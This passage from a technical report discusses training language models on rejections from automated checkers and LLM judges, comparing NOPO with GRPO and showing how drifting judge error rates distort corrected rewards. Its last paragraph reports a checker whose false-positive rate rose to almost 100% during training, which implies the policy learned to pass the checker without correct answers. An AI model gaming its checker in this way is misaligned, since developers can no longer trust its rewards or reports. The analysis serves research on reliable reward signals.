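The push weakens as the answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, which prevents the policy from lowering the answer's probability indefinitely. NOPO also multiplies the loss by the share of the group that the check accepted. If the check accepts two of eight answers, each rejected answer gets a quarter of the full weight. If it rejects all eight, the group has no effect, because nothing indicates where the lost probability should go.

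Xu and colleagues measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct, averaged over five sets of problems. NOPO raised this rate from 46.9% to 52.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 44.9% to 52.1% for Qwen3-8B, while GRPO reached 48.9% and 48.3%. Most of NOPO's advantage over GRPO came from code and logic problems, where a rejection is always right. On OlympiadBench, the only set with an LLM judge, NOPO beat GRPO by 0.9 points with the smaller model and trailed it by 0.5 with the larger. Counting the best of 16 attempts favours policies that keep their answers varied, so the gains may be smaller on a first attempt.

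A judge with a high TPR can still make unreliable rejections. The judge in the worked example rejects 37 good answers and about 19 bad ones out of 1,000, so only a third of its rejections are correct. If half the answers were bad, 86% of its rejections would be correct. Learning from rejections alone therefore suits a policy that is often wrong, and becomes riskier as the policy improves.

### Single verdicts and changing error rates

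Correcting the average score does not show which answers are bad. In the same example, the formula recovers the true share of 92.5%, but an answer the judge accepts has a 94% chance of being good, and one it rejects still has a 66% chance. To remove the bad answers that the judge accepts, a developer needs a better judge or more human checks.

The correction can also make an average less accurate if the error rates have changed since calibration. Suppose a developer calibrates a judge with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 68%, then uses it on a stronger model, where its TNR is only 17%. Zhou and colleagues' experiments found a fall this large. If 80% of the stronger model's answers are good, the judge accepts 88.6% of all its answers, and the outdated correction raises this to 97.6%, even further from the true 80%.

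Error rates can change within a single training run. For example, the false positive rate of Egashira and colleagues' checker rose to almost 100%. New human labels on the policy's latest answers would reveal such a change but could not repair the rewards, because as J approaches zero, the verdicts lose the information that the correction is meant to recover.
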